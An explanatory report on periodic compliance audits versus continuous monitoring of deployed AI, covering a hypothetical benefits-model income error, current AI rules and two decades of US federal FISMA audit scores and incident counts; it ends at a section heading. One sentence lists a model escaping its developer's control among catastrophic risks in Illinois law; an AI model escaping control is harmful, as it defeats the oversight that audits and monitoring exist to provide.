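# Periodic compliance audits and continuous monitoring as checks on deployed AI

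## What are periodic audits and continuous monitoring, and which AI rules require them?

A periodic audit is a review at a fixed interval, often yearly, in which an auditor judges an organisation or a system against stated criteria. Continuous monitoring is the automated collection and review of data about a running system, frequent enough for staff to act on between audits. Organisations use both to check artificial intelligence (AI) after deployment. Tests before release are not enough, because the data, users and software around a model keep changing. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment.

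The dispute over which method works better is older than the current AI rules. Since 2002 the US federal information security law, FISMA, has required yearly evaluations of agencies' security programmes. Each agency's inspector general (IG), an independent watchdog inside the agency, performs or commissions the evaluation. The resulting IG score was a number from 0 to 100 in the early 2010s and later a maturity level from 1 to 5. Critics have long suspected that such evaluations mostly yield compliance artifacts, which are documents produced to show that an organisation met a requirement, whether or not the risk changed. Around 2010 the agencies began to move towards continuous monitoring, and their record is the longest available side-by-side test of the two methods.

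### One fault in a benefits model

Suppose a public agency uses a model to recommend approving or refusing applications for housing benefit, and caseworkers nearly always follow its recommendations. In March the agency redesigns its website, and the new form asks self-employed applicants for their yearly earnings instead of their monthly earnings. Nobody tells the team that runs the model, and the software still treats the figure as one month's income. When a self-employed cleaner who earns $14,000 a year applies, the model recommends refusal because the software treats those earnings as $14,000 a month.

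The agency handles 400 applications a week, 40 of them from self-employed people. The refusal rate in that group rises from 30 to 80 per cent, which adds 20 refusals a week. Nothing changes for the other 360 applicants, so the overall refusal rate rises only from 22 to 27 per cent.

In November the yearly auditor carries out a document review, an audit that examines policies, plans and records without testing the system. She asks for the risk assessment, the report on the tests before launch, the policy on software changes and the minutes of the oversight committee. All of them exist and are in order. If she is careful, she may notice that the model team never signed off the new web form, and she will then record a weakness in change control, which is useful because it points to the cause. But her file contains nothing about the refusals, and by now about 700 people have received a wrong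 answer.

Telemetry, the data that a running system sends out about its state, use or behaviour, would give a different record of the same months. A feed that counts refusals by type of applicant would show the jump in the first week. With 40 self-employed applicants and a usual refusal rate of 30 per cent, the agency expects 12 refusals, with a standard deviation of about 3. It gets 32, nearly seven standard deviations more than expected. The overall count is 108 refusals against an expected 88, only 2.4 standard deviations higher, which a manager could put down to the season. The feed therefore helps only if someone decided beforehand to break the numbers down by employment. Someone also has to check a few files to find out whether the refusals are wrong, since better-paid self-employed people might have begun to apply.

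A third possibility is technical testing, in which the auditor tries the system or its safeguards directly. An auditor who submitted a few invented applications after March would have caught this fault in an afternoon. In February the model would have rightly passed, because the fault had not yet appeared.

The new form is an abrupt case of drift, a change over time in a system's inputs or in how its outputs relate to the truth. Most drift is slower. A failure becomes an incident only when someone reports it. In security, an incident is a reported breach of systems or policy, and in AI it is a reported harm or malfunction in use. The agency therefore has no incidents, despite several hundred failures, until an applicant appeals or a caseworker complains.

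### Frequency, evidence and assessor

Periodic audits and continuous monitoring differ in how often checks happen, what evidence they use and who performs them. Each of these can vary separately, but arguments about "audits versus monitoring" tend to conflate them.

How often a check runs doesn't determine what evidence it uses. A yearly auditor can work from live data by requesting twelve months of logs, and software can do a daily document review by checking that each model has a current risk assessment on file. Checks can also be triggered by events instead of a schedule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, recommends deep periodic assessments for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and automated monitoring for whatever changes from day to day. It also recommends a fresh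 review whenever a company releases a new model or has a serious incident. It argues that an audit conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks", so each one should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. Under that scheme, the February test of the benefits model would have expired when the new form launched, if the form had been listed among the conditions.

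The evidence an audit relies on matters at least as much as how often the audit happens. Documents record what an organisation intended or decided, tests show what a system does with chosen inputs, and live data show what it did with the inputs it received in use. Brundage and colleagues define four "AI Assurance Levels", which rank audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At the lowest level, which they regard as the highest that current practice reaches, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. The levels rank evidence and access, so a company could satisfy a yearly or a daily audit at any of them.

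Checkers who are more independent of a company usually have less access to its AI system. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a typical arrangement in which the company's own teams can inspect everything, including the model's internals and training data. Outside auditors under contract see documentation and run tests under controlled conditions, while regulators may see somewhat more. Academic researchers, campaigners and ordinary users can only enter inputs and look at the outputs, although they sometimes encounter failures that no controlled test produced. The benefits agency's data team could have found the income error quickest. An outsider would have had less reason to play it down, but would have needed the agency's cooperation to see the refusal counts.

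### Two things called continuous monitoring

The phrase "continuous monitoring" covers two activities. Control monitoring tracks whether safeguards such as patches, settings and access rules are in place. Behaviour monitoring tracks what the system, its users or intruders do, and with what results. Brundage and colleagues mix the two when they list "API behavior" and "configuration drift" as things to monitor automatically. An API is the interface through which other software calls a model, so its traffic is behaviour, whereas a configuration is a setting. Such loose usage is common, and Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe the field's shared vocabulary as still "nascent and scattered".

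For the benefits model, a control monitor would check every hour that the approved version is running, that only authorised staff can change it, that logging is on and that the servers have their security updates. These checks would all correctly pass from March to November, because nothing they checked was at fault. A behaviour monitor would track refusal rates, the range of incomes entered into the model, and the share of refusals overturned on appeal.

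Behaviour monitoring is the obvious choice for this fault, but control monitoring has advantages. A patch is either installed or missing, so the evidence is easy to collect, hard to dispute and available before any harm occurs. But control monitoring covers only the safeguards somebody thought to list. Behaviour data are more closely tied to the harm but harder to interpret, because the agency often discovers errors late or never. It learns that a refusal was wrong when the applicant appeals, and many people do not appeal. For this reason, Vadlamani and colleagues treat the auditing of deployed AI as a statistical problem. The auditor sets a constraint, such as a maximum rate of wrongful refusals, uses incomplete data to estimate the probability that the system has violated it, and repeats the estimate as the system and its surroundings change.

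### What current rules require

The table lists the main rules and standards that apply to AI after deployment, as of December 2026. They differ in method and in what they cover. Some apply to particular uses, such as hiring or public benefits, and others to the companies that build the largest general models.

| Rule | Interval | Evidence | Assessor | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
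| EU AI Act, Article 72 (post-market monitoring) | Throughout the system's lifetime | Performance data from deployers and other sources | Provider | General start date 2 August 2026; core high-risk rules delayed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (serious incidents) | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | Provider's report and investigation | Provider, reporting to authorities | As for Article 72 |
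| OMB memorandum M-25-21 (high-impact federal AI) | Ongoing, with periodic human review | Tests and performance data | The agency itself | In force; agencies' deadline was April 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Yearly framework review; incidents within 15 days | Developer's documents and reports | Developer | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Report at each release; incidents within 72 hours | Developer's documents and reports | Developer, under a state office | Amended March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
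| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit; incidents within 72 hours | Internal records and published documents | Independent auditor; developer for incidents | Signed July 2026; in force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring tools) | Bias audit within the year before use | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity | Independent auditor | Enforced since July 2023 |
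| ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management systems) | Yearly surveillance; renewal every three years | Documents, records, interviews | Certification body | Voluntary; published December 2023 |

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, in the chapter *Post-Market Monitoring, Information Sharing and Market Surveillance*, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", so that they can evaluate whether the systems still comply with the Act. The provider is the company that develops the system or markets it under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system, such as the benefits agency, and often holds the data that the provider needs. Article 72 is intended as behaviour monitoring, but the provider must base the monitoring on a written plan and file that plan with the system's technical documentation. An authority that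 read only the plan would be doing a document review of the provider's monitoring.

Under Article 73, the European Union's *Reporting of Serious Incidents* rule, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Serious incidents include breaches of the law that protects fundamental rights, so a run of wrongful benefit refusals might qualify. But all these time limits run from awareness, so in the benefits example none would have started before November. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, as draft guidance from the European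 Commission (2025) confirms. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have a separate duty, under Article 55, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 bind anyone yet, because the European Union postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not these two articles. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July, delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include eligibility for public benefits, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). For AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I, the new date is 2 August 2028. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which kept the general start date of 2 August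 2026.

*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of regulation, therefore records both duties as in force since that day for AI in one group of Annex I products. This may mean little in practice, for two reasons. First, the postponed sections contain the definition of a high-risk system and the requirements against which a provider is supposed to monitor. Second, the amended Act exempts systems already on the market when Chapter III starts to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a plain reading, the provider of a system sold today has no duties for it under Article 72 until such a change. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the same exemption for the Annex III requirements. Systems intended for public authorities get no permanent exemption, but their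 providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, with a template, is due by 2 September 2027 and replaces a binding template that the Commission was to adopt by February 2026.

US federal agencies have had a monitoring duty in force for longer. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems and write an impact assessment before deployment, then monitor them for poor performance and adverse effects, with periodic human review. Each agency judges its own systems throughout, and its chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

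The three state laws regulate developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template that all three share. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, issue a transparency report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's legislature amended its law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and delayed enforcement until January 2027. Davis Polk notes that incident reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the Act.

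Only Illinois adds an outside check. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent audits of this kind. From 2028, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire a third party to audit it each year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from developers' own documents about themselves to independent verification.

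How far an audit goes beyond documents depends on the auditor. Under the Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor judges compliance with the section on frameworks, which roughly means whether the developer wrote, published and followed its own safety framework. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for that, including unredacted ones, though the developer can forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. In the report, the auditor must assess internal controls and describe any material deviations. The audit section doesn't explicitly require the auditor to test a model and gives no right to live data, but it does require the auditor to follow generally accepted standards and best practices, which could come to include tests. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but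 may not tie the fee to the result, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other.

None of this would cover a housing applicant who was wrongly refused. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through causes such as weapons assistance or a model that escapes its developer's control. The definition is deliberately narrow, so few incidents will fall under these laws, and there will be little to compare an audit against.

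New York City's Local Law 144 requires a periodic audit of a tool's behaviour, which shows that the frequency of a check is separate from the kind of evidence it uses. An employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group, normally from data on its real use. Braidwood (2026), the chief executive of a compliance vendor, reports that a state audit of December 2025 called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective".

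Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, a certification body examines whether an organisation has a functioning system for managing AI, with policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The certificate covers the organisation's processes and gives no assurance that a particular model handles data correctly, for example by treating a yearly income as yearly.

Every continuous check in the table is a self-check, while all the checks by outsiders are yearly. None of the rules in the table gives an independent assessor ongoing access to live data. The closest is the Digital Omnibus, which lets the AI Office order access to certain systems, inspect premises and appoint outside auditors. These powers cover systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

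### When a check tracks failures

A check tracks failures if its results differ between systems that later fail and systems that do not, or if it leads to repairs that prevent failures. A check that does neither may still be useful, such as for assigning responsibility after a failure, but it does not guard against failure.

Write *F* for a failure in the year after the check and *B* for a bad result. The check helps predict failure when P(*B* | *F*) exceeds P(*B* | not *F*), meaning that systems that go on to fail are more likely to get a bad result than those that do not. Suppose 20 of 100 benefits systems will fail next year. If auditors give bad marks to 15 of those 20 and to 16 of the other 80, the rates are 75 and 20 per cent, so the marks help predict failure. If they instead give bad marks to 12 of the 20 and to 48 of the 80, both rates are 60 per cent, and the marks don't help a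 minister tell which systems will fail, even though there are 60 bad marks rather than 31.

Repairs can hide how accurate an audit was. Suppose the agencies fix all 31 systems with bad marks in the first case and every fix holds. The only failures left are the five that the auditors passed. Anyone who then compares marks with failures will find that the systems with good marks did worse, and may conclude that the audits were useless, even though they prevented 15 of 20 failures. Measuring this effect requires comparing the audited systems with similar unaudited ones, or with the same systems before audits began. The benefit of continuous monitoring usually comes from prompt repairs. An alarm in the first week, though it comes after the income error has occurred, lets the agency fix the error before it affects most of the 700 applicants.

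Both halves require agreement on what counts as a failure, which can be the hardest part. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer answered that its scores were calibrated, meaning a given score implied the same likelihood of reoffending in either group. The two sides were applying different definitions of fairness to the same data, so more frequent data would not have helped them. An auditor or engineer therefore has to write down a definition of failure before testing whether a check tracks it.

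Failure counts can also mislead, which matters because most studies can count only incidents. Better monitoring detects more failures, so an organisation that improves its telemetry may report more incidents in a year when fewer things went wrong. The benefits agency with no feed on self-employed applicants would have recorded no incidents in October.

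## How does the annual federal security audit work, and what does it measure?

In the yearly FISMA audit, auditors mainly judge whether an agency has security policies, follows them and checks that they work. They also test some systems directly, though how much they test varies by agency. Congress and the auditors have used three different scoring schemes since 2001, so a good mark from 2005 is not equivalent to one today.

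### One yearly cycle

The cycle starts when an agency writes a security plan for each of its computer systems, setting out the safeguards the system needs. Assessors check whether those safeguards are in place, and a senior official then signs an authorisation to operate, a formal decision to run the system and accept the remaining risk. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the executive branch for Congress. Its *Cybersecurity* (2024) counted 6,218 systems at 23 large civilian agencies in fiscal 2022, of which 5,959 had an authorisation. Eleven agencies had authorised every system, while one had authorised only 54 per cent. These figures count signed authorisations, regardless of how much risk the official accepted.

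The agency's chief information officer (CIO) reports on the security programme as a whole. Every quarter the CIO's office sends OMB answers to hundreds of questions. For fiscal 2022 the agencies reported that 85 per cent of their systems used multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password, and that 79 per cent encrypted stored data. They took 20 days on average to resolve an incident, although two took 131 and 168. These figures are all self-reported. OMB has begun to automate some of the reporting.

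FISMA requires the agency's inspector general (IG), or an outside auditor, to independently test a representative subset of the agency's systems and assess its policies and practices. The *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), set 25 metrics, 20 of which recur every year. One metric covers how complete the agency's inventory of systems is, and another covers how well the agency applies patches. The IGs had to submit their ratings by 1 August 2025, two months before the fiscal year ended.

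OMB then reports to Congress on all the agencies and summarizes the year's major incidents. The report for fiscal 2022 appeared in May 2023, seven months after the year closed, and the one for fiscal 2021 took almost a year. The agencies have trouble with the timing too. In GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), an official at the Department of Education said that audit findings arrive in October or November, the department writes its plan of corrections in December, and the next audit begins in February. Many of the same findings then recur because the department hasn't had time to fix them.

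### From letter grades to maturity levels

The House Government Reform Committee, chaired by Tom Davis, the Virginia Republican who had sponsored FISMA, converted the reports of CIOs and IGs into scores out of 100 and then into letter grades. Its *Sixth Report Card on Computer Security at Federal Departments and Agencies* (2006) gave the government as a whole a D+ for 2005, with 67.4 points. That was almost the same as the previous year's score, but well above the 53 points of 2001. Five agencies received an A+, including the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while eight failed, including the departments of Defense and Homeland Security.

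Most of the points were for procedures, and none depended on whether anyone had broken into the agency's systems. An agency could earn 20 points for reviewing its systems during the year, 15 for managing its list of known weaknesses, 15 for following its incident-reporting procedures, and 10 for training, including one just for stating how much it had spent on training. Another 20 were for certification and accreditation, the process that led to an authorisation to operate. The last 20 depended on whether the agency had a security configuration policy, with deductions if too few of its machines followed it.

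Some scores changed too fast to plausibly reflect real changes in security. The Department of the Interior scored 43 points in 2003, 77 in 2004 and 41.5 in 2005. A large department is unlikely to have secured its networks and then lost control of them within two years, so changes in reporting or scoring are a more likely explanation. The Department of Veterans Affairs scored 50 in 2002, 76.5 in 2003 and 50 again in 2004. In 2003 its IG supplied no independent evaluation, and the committee relied on the department's own numbers. Those numbers look inflated, but the departments of Defense and Treasury were also scored on their own numbers that year, and neither department's score fell in 2004.

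The overall grade rose to C-minus for 2006 and C for 2007. But Davis (2008) noted in *Federal Computer Security Report Card* that serious weaknesses at agencies made it harder to judge their security by FISMA criteria alone.

In the early 2010s, when the IG score ran from 0 to 100, the IGs still relied largely on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agency had given its workforce security training. An agency that showed every employee a ten-minute video and one that taught employees to recognise a forged email could both get a yes. CIGIE's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Capstone Report, Fiscal Years 2020–2023* (2024), a trend study by the inspectors general's own council, acknowledges that yes-or-no answers made it difficult to determine effectiveness consistently.

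The 2014 revision of FISMA told the IGs to judge whether security programmes were effective, and by 2017 they had moved every part of the evaluation to a scale of five maturity levels:

- **Level 1, ad hoc:** the agency has no formal policies and reacts to events.
- **Level 2, defined:** it has written policies but does not apply them consistently.
- **Level 3, consistently implemented:** it applies them consistently but lacks measures of whether they work.
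- **Level 4, managed and measurable:** it collects such measures and uses them to make changes.
- **Level 5, optimized:** it has built the policies into its routine and updates them as threats change.

OMB regards Level 4 as effective. The scale is a clear improvement on yes-or-no answers, since an agency can no longer get a high mark for a policy it ignores. But no level requires a particular result. An agency can be at Level 4 even if its measures show that its defences often fail, as long as it collects the measures and acts on them.

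The way the IGs combine the ratings also affects the result. Until 2023 they took the most common level in each area. An agency at Level 2 on three questions in an area and Level 4 on the other four would have been rated Level 4, which counts as effective, although its average was 3.14. Since 2023 the IGs have used averages without automatic rounding, and they have discretion over the final verdict.

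The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), for example, rated the agency at Level 4 overall for fiscal 2025 and at Level 4 on 19 of the 25 metrics. The auditors also found deficiencies in data loss prevention, which is meant to stop sensitive data from leaving the network, in supply chain controls, and in training for particular roles. An overall level can hide such gaps, and an intruder may need only one. The office published the audit on 14 July 2026, more than nine months after the fiscal year ended.

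CIGIE found that the share of federal agencies with an effective programme stayed at about 60 per cent from fiscal 2020 to 2023, among some 85 agencies, most of them small. Ratings still improved on 18 of the 20 core metrics between 2021 and 2023. When the inspectors general cut the evaluation from 57 metrics to 20 in 2022, effective ratings rose by 12 per cent among the large agencies and fell by 9 per cent among the small ones. CIGIE links both changes to the new selection of metrics.

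CIGIE also ran a logistic regression to see which parts of the evaluation were associated with an effective verdict. Scoring one level higher in the "protect" group of metrics, which covers safeguards such as access control and patching, was associated with about 3.3 times the odds of that verdict. The regression shows which ratings matter most to the IGs, but not whether those ratings predict breaches, because it compared one part of the audit with another.

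### The paperwork charge

The best-known complaint came from Bruce Brody, a former security official at the departments of Energy and Veterans Affairs. He said in Nextgov's *Security experts fault FISMA paperwork* in February 2006 that high grades could mean "a lot of compliance but not necessarily a lot of ...". He had seen agencies produce large amounts of paperwork that did not always lead to security fixes. He wanted OMB to recognise continuous network scanning instead, which he thought could replace much of the paperwork for certification and accreditation.

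When the D+ came out a month later, Richard Tracy of the software company Telos also questioned the grades, asking in *A Federal Case* (Carlson, 2006) whether a B only meant that someone "knows how to take the test". Two years later, Nextgov's *Federal computer security grade improves slightly in '07* (2008) reported that industry analysts considered the grades meaningless. Some of these critics had an interest in the matter. Telos sold tools that automated certification, and both of Brody's former departments had failed in the 2004 grades.

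Auditors gave better evidence for the charge at the hearing recorded in the House Government Reform Committee's *No Computer System Left Behind* (2006). Gregory Wilshusen of GAO testified that agencies were reporting a growing share of certified systems. In the same year, eight inspectors general rated their agency's certification process as "poor", and only 13 thought their agency had a substantially complete inventory of its major systems. An agency cannot certify a system it doesn't know it has, so some of the reported percentages left out an unknown number of systems.

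Davis said at that hearing that it was short-sighted to regard FISMA as a paperwork exercise. Leo Scanlon, then head of information security at the National Archives, defended the act more fully in Route Fifty's 2013 article *Is 'fear the auditor' holding back real IT security?*. He argued that FISMA was never meant to be about compliance, and pointed to its opening lines, which describe a framework for "ensuring the effectiveness of information security controls". On this view, the fault lay in how officials applied the act. Compliance was easier to measure, the auditors' reports gave Congress a simple way to grade agencies, and executives responded by trying to "get the IG off my back".

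Scanlon was right about the act's purpose, but the act itself was partly at fault. According to CIGIE, the 2002 act had IGs determine whether an agency complied with the law and related policies, and the 2014 revision also had them judge whether the agency's security programme was effective. Congress reinforced the focus on compliance too, as the act's sponsor published the report cards that awarded 20 points for having a configuration policy.

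Later interviews complicate the charge. In 2022 GAO asked security and technology chiefs at 24 large agencies whether FISMA had improved their programmes. All said it had, 14 "to a great extent" and 10 "to a moderate extent". They were judging programmes they ran themselves, so their agreement is weak evidence. Their reasons are more informative. Some valued having one set of requirements for the whole government. An official at the Social Security Administration said that a legal duty made it easier to persuade the agency's leaders to approve more security work. Even a routine audit can improve security if it helps a security chief get funding.

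In the same interviews, officials described how the audit can take effort away from other security work. An official at the US Agency for International Development said that FISMA work used up staff time that could have gone to managing the firewall or responding to incidents. Another official said that at Social Security, a single employee who misses security training makes the agency non-compliant on that requirement. The agency then has to spend effort on the missing certificate before addressing risks that may be greater.

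### What the metrics count

GAO later surveyed the CIO offices and IGs at the same 24 agencies and published the results in January 2024. Twelve of the 24 CIO offices and ten of 23 IGs said that the metrics do not always accurately evaluate whether a security programme is effective. The IG's office at the General Services Administration could not answer because a contractor does its audit. Fifteen CIO offices and nine IGs wanted the metrics to focus more on risk and less on compliance.

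The IGs' answers are stronger evidence than those of the CIO offices because IGs base their own verdicts on the metrics, while a CIO with a poor rating has an obvious reason to blame them. Still, the survey measured opinion, and fewer than half of the IGs complained about accuracy.

One CIO's office gave GAO an example of how a metric can mislead. An agency has ten systems. Nine consist of a single server each, and all nine encrypt their stored data. The tenth consists of 100,000 devices that hold sensitive data, and it encrypts nothing. OMB asks how many systems encrypt stored data, so the agency truthfully reports nine out of ten, or 90 per cent. Counted by device, the share is

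9 / 100,009 ≈ 0.009 per cent.

If the agency had instead encrypted the large system and neglected the nine servers, it would have protected 99.99 per cent of its devices but reported only 10 per cent. The metric therefore ranks an agency that protects almost none of its devices far above one that protects nearly all of them. It also gives managers a reason to encrypt the nine servers first, since that is quick and raises the figure by 90 points. The government's figure of 79 per cent for stored data has the same weakness because it is a share of systems, and the share of data or devices could be much higher or lower.

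Nobody lied in this example, and more frequent reporting would have produced the same 90 per cent. The remedy is to count devices or give more weight to the systems that hold the most sensitive data.

Twenty-one of the 24 CIO offices also wanted the metrics tied more clearly to performance goals, because without targets they had to guess what a good figure would be. Others wanted OMB to take account of an agency's size. OMB replied that separate metrics for large and small agencies would make comparison harder, and that changing all the metrics every year would prevent it from measuring progress. Both objections are reasonable, but comparing agencies is of limited use if the figure compared is a share of systems that differ in size by a factor of 100,000.

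### Different standards for "effective"

In 2022, GAO described a separate problem with the IGs' verdicts. For fiscal 2020, OMB encouraged the IGs to call a programme effective if at least three of its five groups of metrics were at Level 4 or above. But OMB also allowed them to choose a different standard and didn't explain when they should. The table shows how five agencies fared.

| Agency, fiscal 2020 | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover | IG's verdict |
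|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Effective |
| Energy | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Effective |
| Homeland Security | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | Effective |
| Justice | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | Not effective |
| Office of Personnel Management | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | Not effective |

The Department of Justice did not pass, even though it scored at least as high in every column as the EPA and the Department of Energy, both of which passed. None of the three agencies that passed had met OMB's threshold. The EPA's inspector general (IG) considered Level 3 sufficient and did not test for anything higher. Energy's IG relied on all of the office's work that year, which had found no systemic problems. Homeland Security's IG used raw scores that differed from the published levels.

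Together, these choices make "effective" unreliable for comparing agencies, though each is defensible on its own, since an IG who knows an agency well may judge it better than a formula would. The EPA was rated effective in 2020 with Level 3 throughout, whereas in fiscal 2025 it reached Level 4 overall. The rating also doesn't show how far an agency is from OMB's threshold. Justice was one rating short and the Office of Personnel Management was far below, but both got the same label.

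GAO asked OMB for clearer instructions and for a finer scale than effective or not effective. OMB resisted both requests at first. The request for a finer scale was still open in August 2026, and OMB does not plan to act on it. GAO closed the request for clearer instructions because the 2025 guidance encourages a single, risk-based scoring method. The problem may remain largely unresolved, though, because CISA's 2025 guidance still lets an inspector general rate a programme effective below Level 4. The guidance also tells inspectors general to consider incidents the agency reported during the year, so a rating may already reflect some of the incidents that a researcher would want to compare it with.

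### Technical tests within the audit

A FISMA audit can include technical testing as well as document review. The 2025 guidance lists penetration tests and vulnerability scans among the evidence that an IG should consider. The fiscal 2026 audit of the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) included an internal penetration test, in which testers attack from inside the network, as an intruder with a stolen password might. The NARA Office of Inspector General's *Management Alert* notified the agency of vulnerabilities identified during the audit. A review of policies could easily miss such weaknesses in the network itself.

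Officials told GAO that small agencies tend to have more robust audits than large ones. At large agencies, auditors concentrate on policies and procedures and have time for only limited testing in each division. They also ask some of the same divisions for the same documents every year. The largest agencies, which have the most systems to attack, may therefore get the audits that rely most on documents.

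Agencies can also commission their own tests. In fiscal 2022, 13 of the 23 civilian agencies had a red team, a group authorised to imitate an attacker. But only 318 of the 6,218 systems, about 5 per cent, went through a red-team exercise that year. Automated testing of safeguards covered 20 per cent of systems. Fifteen of the 24 CIO offices told GAO that the metrics on testing set no specific target.

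## Did agencies with better audit scores have fewer incidents?

Between fiscal 2017 and 2022, government-wide totals of reported incidents rose and fell with no visible relation to the number of agencies that passed their audits. In data on individual agencies from 2012 to 2015, when an agency's score rose, it tended to report fewer lost devices and fewer phishing incidents, but only slightly fewer incidents overall. Both comparisons rely on agencies' own counts, which rise when detection improves.

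### The yearly totals

Federal agencies reported 77,183 incidents in fiscal 2015 and 30,899 in fiscal 2016. Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, attribute this 60 per cent fall to a new reporting rule. From 2016, OMB no longer required agencies to report incidents that had no impact on their operations, and the government warned in its report for that year that the figure was not comparable with earlier ones. Any comparison with audit results therefore has to use incident counts from only before or only after the rule changed.

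GAO's *OMB Should Improve Information Security Performance Metrics* (2024) treats the incident totals from 2017 to 2022 as a single series. The table lists them beside the number of large civilian agencies whose inspectors general judged their security programmes effective.

| Fiscal year | Reported incidents | Agencies with an effective programme (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 35,277 | 6 |
| 2018 | 31,107 | 6 |
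| 2019 | 28,581 | 5 |
| 2020 | 30,819 | 7 |
| 2021 | 32,543 | 5 |
| 2022 | 30,659 | 8 |

The number of effective programmes in a year had almost no linear relationship with the number of incidents. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.04, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none. If effective programmes prevented incidents, years with more of these programmes should have had fewer incidents, but the year with the fewest incidents, 2019, was one of the two years with the fewest effective programmes.

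Six points can't rule out a relation, though. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.82 to +0.80, which includes both a strong benefit and a strong harm. Leaving out 2019 changes the correlation to −0.52, and leaving out 2022 changes it to +0.16. OMB later corrected the 2022 total to 29,319, which by itself changes the correlation to −0.21. The ratings also varied little, between five and eight agencies, and the IGs did not all apply the same standard. Even a real benefit could be hidden in such data, since incidents might fall at the agencies that improved while rising elsewhere.

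The 2023 data add little to the comparison. OMB's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* reports 32,211 incidents, 9.9 per cent more than the corrected figure for 2022, while the number of large agencies with an effective programme stayed at eight. GAO's cybersecurity page still used the 2023 total in October 2026.

About 99 per cent of those incidents fell into the two lowest severity classes, which the government's scale describes as "unsubstantiated or inconsequential". Officials placed 31 incidents in the medium class, up from one the year before, and none in any higher class. A security programme could therefore stop every serious intrusion and hardly change the total number of incidents. OMB cautions that nobody can tell from the severity classes whether overall risk rose or fell.

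### OMB's claim about 2019

OMB drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same series in its report for fiscal 2019, which linked that year's 8 per cent fall in incidents to the "continued maturation" of agencies' security programmes, according to Security Magazine. As evidence it cited a separate risk assessment, in which the number of agencies rated "managing risk" rose from 33 in 2017 to 62 in 2018 and 72 in 2019.

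Over those three years, the correlation between that number and the incident total is about −0.99. But any two series that move steadily in opposite directions for three years will have a correlation close to −1, whether or not one causes the other. The IGs did not see the same improvement at the large agencies, where the number of effective programmes was six in the first two years and five in the third.

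The claim did not hold over the following two years. Counting agencies of all sizes, the IGs found 45 effective programmes in 2019 and 55 in 2021, but reported incidents rose by 14 per cent over the same period. OMB had cautioned in 2019 that the fall in incidents did not mean that the threat to the government had diminished.

### Major incidents

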